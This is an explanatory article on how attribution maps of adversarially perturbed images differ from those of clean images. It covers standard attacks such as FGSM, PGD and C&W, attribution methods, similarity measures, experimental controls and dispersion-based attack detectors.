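# How attribution maps of adversarial images differ from those of clean images, and what the difference shows

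## Adversarial images and attribution maps

An adversarial image is one that someone has deliberately altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that an image classifier mislabels it. An attribution map gives each pixel or region of an image a score that estimates how much it contributed to one of the classifier's outputs. The map can be displayed in colour as a heatmap. Since about 2018, researchers have compared the maps of adversarial images with those of correctly classified clean images, both to detect attacks and to learn what an attack changes in a network's computation.

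Most of the early experiments used small convolutional networks, which slide learned filters across an image. They also used a few standard image datasets: MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (32×32-pixel colour images in 10 and 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes).

### The classifier's outputs

A classifier receives an image as a long list of numbers $x$, the brightness values of its pixels, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write $Z(x)$ for the raw numbers that the network produces just before its final step, one per class. These are the logits. The final step, the softmax function, turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

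$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

The label is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. If a network produces logits of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "truck", the probabilities are about 88%, 12% and just under 1%. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between the logits.

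The most important difference here is the margin, the predicted class's logit minus the runner-up's, which is 2 in the example. The two classes tie where the margin is zero, and these points form the decision boundary. A small margin therefore means that the image is near the boundary, though its distance in pixel values also depends on how steeply the logits change around it.

### Small changes that alter the label

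An attack may be targeted, when the attacker wants one particular wrong label, or untargeted, when any wrong label will do. Either way, the altered image $x'$ has to stay close to the clean image $x$, and researchers measure closeness in three main ways. The $L_0$ distance counts the pixels that differ. The $L_2$ distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single value.

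A dense attack that shifts every pixel of a 32-by-32 greyscale image by 0.01 produces an $L_0$ distance of 1,024 (the number of pixels changed), an $L_2$ distance of 0.32 and an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.01. A sparse attack that shifts a single pixel by 0.32 produces the same $L_2$ distance, but an $L_0$ distance of 1 and an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.32. The two attacks may well change an attribution map differently. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the three distances perfectly measures what a human eye would notice.

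Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such small shifts can fool even a linear model if its input has enough dimensions. In a linear model, the margin is a weighted sum of the input values. If the attacker moves each of $n$ values by $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the margin, and the weights have average size $m$, the margin falls by $\epsilon m n$. With 3,072 values (a CIFAR picture in three colours), an average weight of 0.1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, the fall is about 3.1, enough to overturn the margin of 2 in the example above. Random noise of the same size changes the margin far less because its effects mostly cancel out.

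### The attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues derived from this argument, applies the same recipe to a real network in one step. It uses the gradient of the loss $L$, a number that measures how badly the output fits the true label $y$:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

The attack changes every value whose gradient is not zero by exactly $\epsilon$, so it is dense and stays within an $L_\infty$ limit. Goodfellow and colleagues fooled GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, with an $\epsilon$ of 0.007, about the smallest change an 8-bit image file can record.

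Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$. After each one it moves the image back into the permitted set $x+\mathcal{S}$ if the step has left it, an operation written $\Pi$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big)$$

The search usually starts from a random point inside the permitted set. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted it 100,000 times around the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly, although the end points lay far apart. One clean image therefore has many adversarial versions of about equal strength, and comparing its attribution map with that of a single adversarial image tests only one of them.

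DeepFool looks for the nearest wrong label. It treats the network as if it were linear, computes the shortest step to the boundary, takes it, and repeats until the label changes. With only two classes, and with $f$ as the function whose sign decides between them, the step in *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) is

$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert_2^2}\,\nabla f(x)$$

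The length of a DeepFool step is $|f|$ divided by the norm of the gradient of $f$, so the estimated distance to the decision boundary depends on both the margin and the steepness of $f$. DeepFool keeps the $L_2$ distance from the clean image small and generally changes many pixels slightly.

Carlini and Wagner designed attacks for all three distances, and the $L_2$ version, usually just "C&W", appears in most of the comparisons. It minimises the squared size of the change plus a constant times the following penalty, where $t$ is the target class:

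$$\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The penalty keeps falling until the target's logit exceeds every other logit by $\kappa$, and then stays flat. The confidence setting $\kappa$ is therefore a margin that the attacker chooses in advance. Carlini and Wagner set it to 0 in their main attacks, which yields images that have only just crossed the decision boundary. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), another slight change to such an image may undo the misclassification. A larger $\kappa$ requires more distortion but makes the misclassification more robust, so the term "C&W image" is ambiguous unless the experimenter reports $\kappa$.

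FGSM has no such stopping point, since it always applies the largest change allowed, even when a smaller one would have fooled the network. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked one MNIST network with a large $\epsilon$ of 0.25 and found that the network gave its wrong answers with an average confidence of 97.6%.

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), a sparse attack, uses gradients to rank pairs of pixels by how much changing them would raise the target class's score and lower the others. It changes the highest-ranked pair and repeats both steps until the label flips or the number of altered pixels reaches a limit. The ranking is itself a kind of attribution map, so a researcher who inspects JSMA images with an attribution map is using the same kind of tool that selected the altered pixels.

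The Pixel Attack in later comparisons builds on *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017). That attack alters one, three or five pixels, with no limit on how far each can change. Its search maintains 400 candidate changes, each a position and a colour, generates new ones from them, and keeps the better of each parent and child. The search needs the network's output probabilities but not its gradients. On the original CIFAR-10 test images, changing a single pixel fooled the classifier in 22.6% to 35.2% of cases, depending on the network.

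Boundary Attack needs even less information. *ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes the attacker as seeing only the label that the model returns and using it to reduce the $L_2$ distance.

An adversarial patch is a conspicuous pattern that the attacker optimises and places over one contiguous region of the image, leaving the rest unchanged.

### Attribution methods

An attribution method takes a model and an image and returns a score $\phi_i$ for each input value $i$. The scores account for one output $f_c(x)$, the logit or probability of a chosen class $c$, called the explained class. Methods differ in what they count as a contribution. A two-pixel model from *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows these differences clearly. Its output is the product $x_1x_2$, and both pixels have the value 1, so the output is 1.

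The input gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each input value, $\partial f_c/\partial x_i$. In the two-pixel model, it gives each pixel a score of 1. Many authors plot its absolute value and call the result a saliency map. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) objected that a slope does not explain a decision in the strict sense, because it describes which changes would make a picture more or less like a car, while the reader of a heatmap usually wants to know which parts already make it look like one.

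Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the value itself:

$$\phi_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

A black pixel always scores zero because its value is 0, no matter how much the network relies on it being black. In the two-pixel model, both scores are again 1, and their sum is greater than the output.

Both methods fail when the output has levelled off. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, give the example of a one-pixel function that rises with $x$ up to 1 and stays flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, and so is any score that uses only the slope at that point, although the pixel is the sole reason for the output. Integrated gradients gets round this by averaging the slope along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$, often all black, to the actual image:

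$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(x' + a(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,da$$

In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the score is 1, which is the correct value. In this formula $x'$ is the baseline, though the literature also uses the symbol for an adversarial image. The scores always add up to the output for the image minus the output for the baseline. In the two-pixel model with a black baseline, each pixel gets ½. If the baseline instead has the first pixel at 1 and the second at 0, the scores are 0 and 1. Sarpong and Commey regard both answers as valid relative to their own baselines.

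Leave-one-out needs no gradients. It masks one value at a time, commonly by setting it to 0, and records how far the output falls:

$$\phi_i = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{(i)})$$

Here $x_{(i)}$ is the image with value $i$ masked. A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values, so the method needs 3,072 further runs of the model. Yang and colleagues built their detector on this method. They compute the attributions from the probability of whichever class the model predicts for the image. Masking one square patch at a time, known as occlusion, needs fewer runs but gives a coarser map.

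SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) also masks pixels, but in combinations. It uses the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory and divides a joint payoff among players. If pixels are added to an empty picture one at a time, a pixel's Shapley value is the average change in the output when it is added, taken over all possible orders. In the two-pixel model, the whole output appears when the second pixel is added, so each pixel averages ½. An exact calculation takes on the order of $2^d$ evaluations for $d$ pixels, so practical versions sample combinations or group pixels. They also have to replace absent pixels with something, and the choice of replacement can change the scores considerably.

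Grad-CAM works with regions. A late convolutional layer yields a stack of coarse grids $A^k$, the feature maps, each of which records where in the picture some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each grid by its average gradient over the $N$ grid positions, adds the grids up, and sets negative totals to zero:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad M_{uv} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{uv}\Big)$$

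Software then enlarges the small map $M$ to the size of the image. The enlarged map can show that the upper left of the image mattered, but not which pixels did.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and works backwards. Each neuron passes its score, here called relevance, down to the neurons that fed it, roughly in proportion to what they contributed, until the relevance reaches the pixels. The governing idea is conservation: the total stays the same from one layer to the next, so the relevance of all pixels together equals the output,

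$$\sum_i R_i = f_c(x)$$

There are several rules for dividing the relevance, and some give up a little of this exactness for numerical stability.

| Method | A high score means that | Sign | The scores add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | a slightly higher pixel value would raise the output steeply | yes, unless plotted as absolute values | no fixed total |
| Gradient times input | the pixel's value, at the present slope, pushes the output up | yes | the output, for a purely linear model |
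| Integrated gradients | the move from baseline to actual value accounts for much of the output | yes | output minus baseline output |
| Leave-one-out | the output falls sharply without the pixel | yes | no fixed total |
| SHAP | the pixel raises the output on average, whichever others are present | yes | output minus reference output |
| Grad-CAM | the region contains patterns that favour the class | no, negatives become zero | no fixed total |
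| LRP | the pixel received much of the evidence for the class | yes | the output |

A negative score in a signed map generally marks evidence against the explained class. The exception is the input gradient, where a negative score means only that brightening the pixel would lower the output.

Because the methods' definitions differ so much, their maps can be expected to disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction stayed below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both ranked the features identically. A difference between an adversarial and a clean map is informative only if the same method, with the same baseline and settings, produced both.

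### Rates of detection

Several of the experiments reduce each map to one number, such as how widely its scores are spread, and check how well that number separates adversarial from clean images. A detector flags every image whose number exceeds a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of adversarial images it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean images it flags.

Suppose four adversarial images have the values 9, 7, 6 and 3, and four clean ones have 5, 4, 2 and 1. A threshold of 5.5 catches three of the four adversarial images and no clean ones, for a true-positive rate of 75% and a false-positive rate of 0%. Lowering it to 2.5 catches all four adversarial images but also flags two clean ones, which raises the false-positive rate to 50%.

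The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly drawn adversarial image has a higher value than a randomly drawn clean one, counting a tie as half. In the example, the adversarial image has the higher value in 14 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.875. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

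A detector with a high AUC can still miss most adversarial images when few false alarms are allowed. Yang and colleagues tested their detector, which uses leave-one-out scores for several layers of the network, against C&W images on a CIFAR-100 model and obtained an AUC of 0.958. It caught 88% of the adversarial images when they allowed false alarms on 10% of clean images, but only 7% when they allowed them on 1%. A deployed classifier would presumably receive far more clean images than adversarial ones, so the detection rate at a low false-positive rate is often the more important measure.

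### The question

Yang and colleagues began by observing that C&W attacks on CIFAR-10 images drastically altered the leave-one-out maps, although they could see no difference in the images themselves. This roughly fits the view of Nielsen and colleagues that a good map should change markedly when an attack changes the decision, but stay the same under a small disturbance that doesn't change the decision.

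Real maps do not reliably meet the second requirement. Yang and colleagues themselves cite work by Ghorbani and colleagues in which gradient-based maps were sensitive to small perturbations. A changed map is therefore not enough to show that an image was attacked. If the label has changed too, the map may differ because it explains a different class.

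## What is compared with what

A researcher can make four maps from a clean image and its adversarial version, one of each image for the true class and one of each for the adversarial class, the wrong label that the attack produces. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, drew all four for a photograph of a badger that a C&W attack had turned into a "computer". They used class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM. CAM weights the feature maps by the network's final-layer weights instead of by gradients. The attack weakened the region that had counted most in the "badger" map, and in the "computer" map it strengthened the region that already counted towards that label in the clean photograph. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*,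 saw the same pattern in a picture of a monkey that a PGD attack had turned into a "fish".

The usual comparison uses only two of the four maps, with each image explained for its predicted class. Xu and colleagues open their paper with such a pair, a clean image of a dog explained for "Japanese spaniel" and its adversarial version explained for "bullfrog". Both the image and the explained class change between the two maps, so we can't tell from the pair which change caused the difference. Kotyan and Vargas (2021), in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, avoided this problem by also mapping both images for the true class and for the adversarial class.

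### A four-pixel example

Take a linear classifier with four pixels and two classes. Class A has the weights (2, 1, −1, 0) and class B has (0, 1, 1, 1). The clean image (0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4) gives logits of 1.5 for A and 1.3 for B, so its label is A. An attacker lowers the first pixel by 0.05 and raises the third and fourth by 0.05. The image is now (0.65, 0.5, 0.45, 0.45), the logits are 1.35 and 1.40, and the label is B. Gradient times input multiplies each pixel by its weight, which gives these four maps:

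| | Explained for A (true class) | Explained for B (adversarial class) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | (1.4, 0.5, −0.4, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4) |
| Adversarial image | (1.3, 0.5, −0.45, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0.45, 0.45) |

The usual comparison is between the top left map and the bottom right one. Their absolute differences add up to 2.7, and the first pixel goes from being the strongest evidence to being none. But the clean image's maps for A and B also differ by 2.6. With the class held fixed, the attack changes the map for A by only 0.15 and the map for B by 0.10.

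This example is linear, and deep networks are not. In a linear model the gradient is simply the list of weights, so it is the same for every image, as Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) point out in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. In a deep network the perturbation can also change the gradients. If a pixel goes from $x$ to $x'$ and its gradient from $g$ to $g'$, its score changes by

$$x'g' - xg = (x'-x)\,g + x'(g'-g)$$

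A linear model has only the first term, which stays small if the change to the pixel is small and the pixel's weight is moderate. The second term can be large even for a pixel the attacker did not change. Fixed-class comparisons in deep networks may therefore show differences much larger than 0.15, and a switch of class cannot explain them.

Comparing maps for the same class is less useful if the researcher looks at only one class. Boopathy and colleagues built attacks that fooled the classifier while keeping the CAM for the true class as close as possible to the original. In their example image, the map for the adversarial class correlated even less with its clean counterpart than it did after an ordinary PGD attack. They recommend averaging the summed absolute difference over both classes, and prove that this average has a minimum for any method whose scores add up to the logit.

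The proof is short. If the scores in a map add up to a logit, the map must change in total by at least as much as the logit does, a step that Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019) also use in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*. To change the label from $y$ to $y'$, the attack has to close the whole clean margin by lowering one logit, raising the other, or both. With $\phi^c(x)$ as the map of image $x$ for class $c$, it follows that

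$$\tfrac12\Big(\lVert\phi^{y}(x)-\phi^{y}(x')\rVert_1+\lVert\phi^{y'}(x)-\phi^{y'}(x')\rVert_1\Big)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\big(f_y(x)-f_{y'}(x)\big)$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values. In the four-pixel example, the left side is 0.125 and the right side is 0.10. The result covers integrated gradients too, because the baseline's output cancels when the class stays the same. It does not guarantee a visible change, though. Spread over thousands of pixels, a difference of this size could easily escape the eye, and for a clean image that was already near the decision boundary the minimum is close to zero.

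### Measures of difference

Most measures serve a paired comparison, which sets the map of an adversarial image against the map of the clean image it came from. Applied to the four-pixel example, three of them give the following results:

| Maps compared | What changes | Summed absolute difference | Cosine similarity | Kendall's rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean for A, adversarial for B | image and class | 2.70 | 0.06 | −0.2 |
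| Clean for A, clean for B | class only | 2.60 | 0.08 | −0.2 |
| Clean for A, adversarial for A | image only | 0.15 | above 0.99 | 1 |
| Clean for B, adversarial for B | image only | 0.10 | above 0.99 | 1 |

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two maps, each treated as a vector with one score per pixel. The vectors' lengths don't affect it, so a map with every score halved still counts as identical to the original.

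Rank correlation ignores the sizes of the scores and compares only their order. Spearman's version compares each pixel's place in the two rankings. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) defines Kendall's version as the number of pixel pairs in the same order in both maps minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the sum of the two. In the first row of the table, two pairs agree, three disagree and one is tied, which gives −0.2. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) instead describes Kendall's measure as the proportion of pairs in the same order, which would be 0.4 for the same two maps if the tied pair is left out. Unrelated maps score about 0 under the first definition and about 0.5 under the second, so a reader has to check which one an experiment used. Spearman's and Kendall's measures both give an unimportant background pixel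 the same weight as a decisive one. If most of a map is background with scores near zero, tiny changes there can lower the correlation considerably even when the highlighted object stays in the same place.

Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-scored pixels that the two maps have in common. It doesn't account for the other pixels, the order within the top $k$, or how far a highlight moves, so a one-pixel shift can reduce the overlap as much as a jump across the picture. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore also measured how far each map's centre of mass moved, and found that this agreed best with the change people perceive. In their experiments, random noise lowered the top-$k$ overlap considerably but left the overall shape of the maps mostly unchanged.

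The choice between rank correlation and top-$k$ overlap can decide the result. Singh and colleagues measured how well integrated gradients maps withstood an attack that targets the maps but keeps the label. They compared two networks that classify photographs of house numbers, an ordinary one and one trained on PGD images. Adversarial training made the maps much less stable as measured by top-$k$ overlap, which was 60% for the ordinary network and 40% for the adversarially trained one. Kendall's correlation, on a scale up to 100, barely differed between them, at 56.5 and 55.6.

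The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from research on image quality. It compares two maps $A$ and $B$ window by window, always at the same position, and averages the results. For one window, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) give it in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* as

$$\frac{C + 2\,m_A m_B}{C + m_A^2 + m_B^2}\cdot\frac{D + 2\,v_{AB}}{D + v_A + v_B}$$

where $m$ is the mean score in the window, $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the variances and $v_{AB}$ is the covariance, and where $C$ and $D$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical maps score 1.

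Binder and colleagues show that noise alone can push the index close to zero. Two unrelated maps have a covariance of 0. If their scores lie between 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and $D$ has its default value of 0.0009, the second factor is about 0.01. A noisy attribution method will therefore appear to show a drastic change whatever happens to the image, and Binder and colleagues note that gradients in common networks behave rather like noise. Very small scores cause the opposite error. If the standard deviation is 0.001 and the means are similar, the constants dominate the calculation and two unrelated maps score above 0.99.

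A similarity well above zero isn't strong evidence that an attack left the explanation intact, because two maps of the same photograph share some structure anyway. Binder and colleagues replaced the upper layers of an ImageNet classifier with random weights and found that the LRP maps kept much of their structure. For example, the surface of a lake and a stretch of grass were still marked irrelevant, because the lower layers responded to them only weakly.

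Dispersion describes how widely the scores within one map are spread. One measure is the interquartile range, the distance between the values that cut off the lowest and the highest quarter of the scores. Dispersion can be computed without a matching clean image, so it suits detectors that see only one image at a time. It also suits population comparisons, which compare the distribution of a statistic over many adversarial images with its distribution over many clean ones. Dispersion doesn't depend on where the scores are in the map, so shuffling them would leave it unchanged. It does depend on which class is explained. In the four-pixel example, the distance from the lowest to the highest score is 1.8 for the clean image explained for A, but 0.5 for both the clean and the adversarial image explained for B, so the difference comes from the change of explained class rather than from the attack's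 change to the image.

### Absolute values and rescaling

Many researchers take the absolute values of the scores before they apply any of these measures. This can hide large changes, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and compared the maps before and after. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the Spearman correlation of the absolute scores stayed high, and the outline of a bird remained recognisable in the maps. The correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. They changed the network, not the image, but an attack that turns evidence for a class into evidence against it would be just as hard to see in absolute scores. In the four-pixel example, the third pixel goes from −0.4 to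 0.45 in the usual comparison, a change of 0.85. With absolute values, the change is only 0.05, and the total difference falls from 2.7 to 1.9.

Rescaling each map separately can create an apparent change or hide a real one. Software often divides a map by its highest score so that the brightest pixel always has the same colour. The second pixel in the example contributes 0.5 to each predicted class. After rescaling, it has a score of 0.36 in the clean map for A (0.5 divided by 1.4) and 1 in the adversarial map for B, so it seems to have become nearly three times as important. If an attack instead halved every pixel's contribution, the rescaled map would not change.

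There can be good reasons to rescale. Ghorbani and colleagues divide the absolute scores by their total to see whether the relative importance of pixels has changed, and a comparison between attribution methods needs a common scale. But Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that their own rescaling, to a range from −1 to 1, may discard a method's particular properties, such as the meaningful total of integrated gradients scores. Boopathy and colleagues' minimum doesn't apply to maps rescaled in this way. Xu and colleagues divide all four of their maps by the highest value among them, which makes the maps readable and keeps the differences in strength.

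### Structural similarity in brain scans

Douglas and Vasheghani Farahani (2020), in *On the Similarity of Deep Learning Representations Across Didactic and Adversarial Examples*, used a paired measure of this kind on medical images. They took magnetic resonance scans of 1,000 young people, half of them with a diagnosis of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and trained an eight-layer convolutional network to tell the two groups apart from slices through two deep brain structures, the amygdala and the caudate. They then added noise to the scans and compared the maps of each scan before and after. Their measure, relevance structural similarity analysis (RSSA), applies SSIM to the maps instead of the pictures:

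$$\mathrm{RSSA} = l\cdot c\cdot s$$

Here $l$ compares the average level of the two maps, $c$ their contrast and $s$ their pattern. Douglas and Vasheghani Farahani computed this index for LRP and for LIME, which masks groups of pixels in random combinations and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. They concluded that the LRP maps were more stable.

Douglas and Vasheghani Farahani call the altered scans adversarial, but the changes were random noise that nobody had optimised to fool the network. The noise followed three statistical distributions that occur in scanners, and adding it to every scan had little effect on the network's accuracy. The study therefore measures how much maps change under random noise, which is a useful baseline for studying attacks but provides little evidence of how attacks change maps. Douglas and Vasheghani Farahani also describe the noise as data augmentation,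 which normally means that the network trains on it, and they do not state whether the same trained network produced both maps of a pair. If two different networks did, some of the difference between the maps comes from the networks.

In a further test, Douglas and Vasheghani Farahani placed a small picture of a panda outside the brain, on one side for the ADHD scans and on the other for the rest, so that the panda's position alone was enough to classify a scan. LRP and LIME both still assigned a good deal of relevance to the brain. The researchers took this to mean that the network did not rely on the panda alone. Another possibility is that the methods respond to any detailed structure in a picture, since Adebayo and colleagues found that some attribution maps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, which contains no trained model.

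### Reference images

Clean, correctly classified images are not a sufficient reference, because adversarial images differ from them in several ways at once. They have a different predicted class, the prediction is wrong, the margin is often small, and the pixels contain a disturbance. Each of these can occur without an attack, so a sound study needs four further groups:

- clean images explained for the adversarial class
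- naturally misclassified images
- clean images that the network classifies with low confidence
- clean images with random noise of the same size as the attack.

The easiest of these controls is to compute the clean image's attribution map for the adversarial class, since this needs no new images. In the four-pixel example, it accounted for nearly the whole difference. With an untargeted attack, the experimenter doesn't know the adversarial class in advance but can identify it once the attack has succeeded.

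Naturally misclassified images are unaltered photographs that the network gets wrong. If their maps resemble those of adversarial images, the maps are a sign of error in general. A detector that used them might still usefully warn of unreliable predictions, but it would also flag many unaltered photographs as adversarial. These images have no correctly classified partner, so they can only be used in a population comparison.

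Low-confidence clean images matter most for attacks that stop just past the decision boundary, as C&W does when its confidence setting is 0. Any statistic that varies with the margin will separate such images from confidently classified photographs, whether or not it responds to the attack. The remedy is to compare images with similar outputs. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *Rethinking Robustness*, although their aim is to evaluate attribution methods and not to study attacks. They count two images as similar only if they are close in $L_2$ distance and the predicted class's logit is nearly the same for both:

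$$|F_y(x)-F_y(\tilde x)|\le\delta,\qquad \lVert \tilde x-x\rVert_2\le\rho$$

In a comparison with adversarial images, it is better to match images on the margin between the top two logits than on the predicted class's logit alone. An image with logits of 5, 3 and 0 and one with logits of 5, 4.9 and 0 have the same logit for the predicted class, but their margins are 2 and 0.1.

Random noise provides a baseline for how much the maps change without an attack. Ghorbani and colleagues randomly shifted every pixel of 512 correctly classified ImageNet pictures up or down by 8 steps on the 0–255 scale. The labels stayed the same, but on average less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels remained in the top 1,000. This held for the input gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP. A 30% overlap between an adversarial map and the clean map would therefore be unremarkable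 under these conditions.

A related measure, Max-Sensitivity, uses the largest change instead of the average. Sarpong and Commey define it as the greatest distance between an image's map and the map of any other image within a given radius. Checking all of those images is infeasible, so *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) approximates the maximum with 50 random perturbations per image, each of up to 0.1. It keeps the explained class fixed and rescales the maps to the same length before comparing them.

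Noise of "the same size" as an attack can match it in one distance but not in another. Shifting every value up or down by $\epsilon$ at random matches an FGSM image in $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$, apart from pixels at the limits of the brightness range. For other attacks, the experimenter can shuffle the values of the perturbation to random positions, which also preserves all three distances. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) describes an attack that alters the map while keeping the label, and compares it with Gaussian noise of the same nominal strength. The attack changed the maps more than the noise did, both on a convolutional network and on a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier. However, the attacked images were also slightly less similar to the originals, as measured by SSIM, than the noisy ones were, so some of the difference may come from the larger disturbance.

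Noise alone can also change the predicted label. Kiourti and colleagues added uniform noise of up to 0.05 to an example image, and the network misclassified about half of the noisy images. At 0.06 it misclassified 85%. Experimenters should report the noisy images that kept their label separately from those that lost it, because the predicted-class maps of the second group again reflect a change of class as well as a change of image.

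## How widely the scores are spread

The best-documented difference between adversarial and clean images as groups is in the spread of their attribution scores. Yang and colleagues found that leave-one-out scores usually vary more within an adversarial image's map than within a clean image's map. Their detector, ML-LOO (multi-layer leave-one-out), relies on this finding.

### Three measures of dispersion

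Yang and colleagues tried three statistics. For a map with $d$ scores $\phi_i$ and mean $\bar\phi$, the standard deviation (SD), the median absolute deviation (MAD) and the interquartile range (IQR) are

$$\mathrm{SD}=\sqrt{\tfrac1d\sum_i(\phi_i-\bar\phi)^2},\qquad \mathrm{MAD}=\mathrm{median}_i\,\big|\phi_i-\mathrm{median}_j\,\phi_j\big|,\qquad \mathrm{IQR}=Q(0.75)-Q(0.25)$$

where $Q(p)$ is the value below which a share $p$ of the scores lies. The three can disagree, as two invented maps of nine pixels show:

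| Map | Scores | SD | MAD | IQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | −0.02, −0.01, −0.01, 0, 0, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Diffuse | −0.20, −0.15, −0.10, −0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The diffuse map is ten times as dispersed as the concentrated one by MAD and IQR, but less than half as dispersed by SD. A single decisive pixel dominates the SD, while the IQR ignores the highest and lowest quarters of the scores. A large IQR therefore means that the scores of ordinary pixels, often background, differ from one another. The intuition behind the method, according to Al Bared and Nassar's *Segmentation Fault* (2021), is that in a clean image a few foreground pixels score high and the background majority scores low, and that an attack blurs this division.

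### The result on CIFAR-10

Yang and colleagues trained a 20-layer ResNet (a convolutional network with shortcuts between its layers) on CIFAR-10 and attacked its test images with C&W. Histograms of all three statistics differed markedly between adversarial and clean images. They report that most adversarial images had a larger dispersion than an arbitrary clean image, not just larger than their own originals. Taken literally, this is a modest claim, roughly equivalent to an AUC above 0.5, and it doesn't support their further remark that the difference is universal across images.

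Al Bared and Nassar used the interquartile range to measure the spread of the predicted class's attribution scores on their own CIFAR-10 network. They gave this single value to three standard classifiers, which distinguished C&W images from clean ones with AUCs between 0.917 and 0.946.

The SD also separated the groups. If an attack only spread the evidence from one decisive region thinly over the picture, the IQR would rise but the SD could fall, as in the two invented maps. A rise in all three statistics fits better with scores that have grown larger overall.

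In an appendix, Yang and colleagues compared the statistics on C&W, JSMA and PGD images and found that the IQR had the largest AUC for all three attacks, by a small margin. They also computed the IQR of integrated gradients maps for FGSM, C&W and JSMA images. This IQR separated adversarial from clean images, but less well than the IQR of leave-one-out scores.

### Closeness to the decision boundary

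Yang and colleagues conjecture that attacks push images into an unstable region of the decision surface. A simpler possible explanation is how they calculate the scores. They measure the fall in the predicted class's probability, which is much more sensitive to any change when an image is near the decision boundary.

As an illustration, take a classifier with two classes. The probability of the predicted class is then the logistic function of the margin $m$, $\sigma(m)=1/(1+e^{-m})$. Suppose that masking a certain pixel always lowers the margin by 1, so that its leave-one-out score is $\sigma(m)-\sigma(m-1)$:

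| Image | Margin | Probability | Probability after masking | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently classified clean image | 5 | 0.993 | 0.982 | 0.011 |
| Adversarial image just past the boundary | 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.310 | 0.240 |
| High-confidence adversarial image | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.99988 | 0.00008 |

The pixel has the same effect on the margin in every row, yet its score is about 21 times larger at a margin of 0.2 than at a margin of 5. Most pixels have far smaller effects, and their scores are approximately the effect on the margin multiplied by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability. This factor is the same for every pixel in a map, so it scales the dispersion of the small scores too. It rises about 37-fold as the margin falls from 5 to 0.2. An attack could therefore produce the whole difference in dispersion without changing any pixel's effect on the margin, and a clean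 image near the boundary would have an equally dispersed map.

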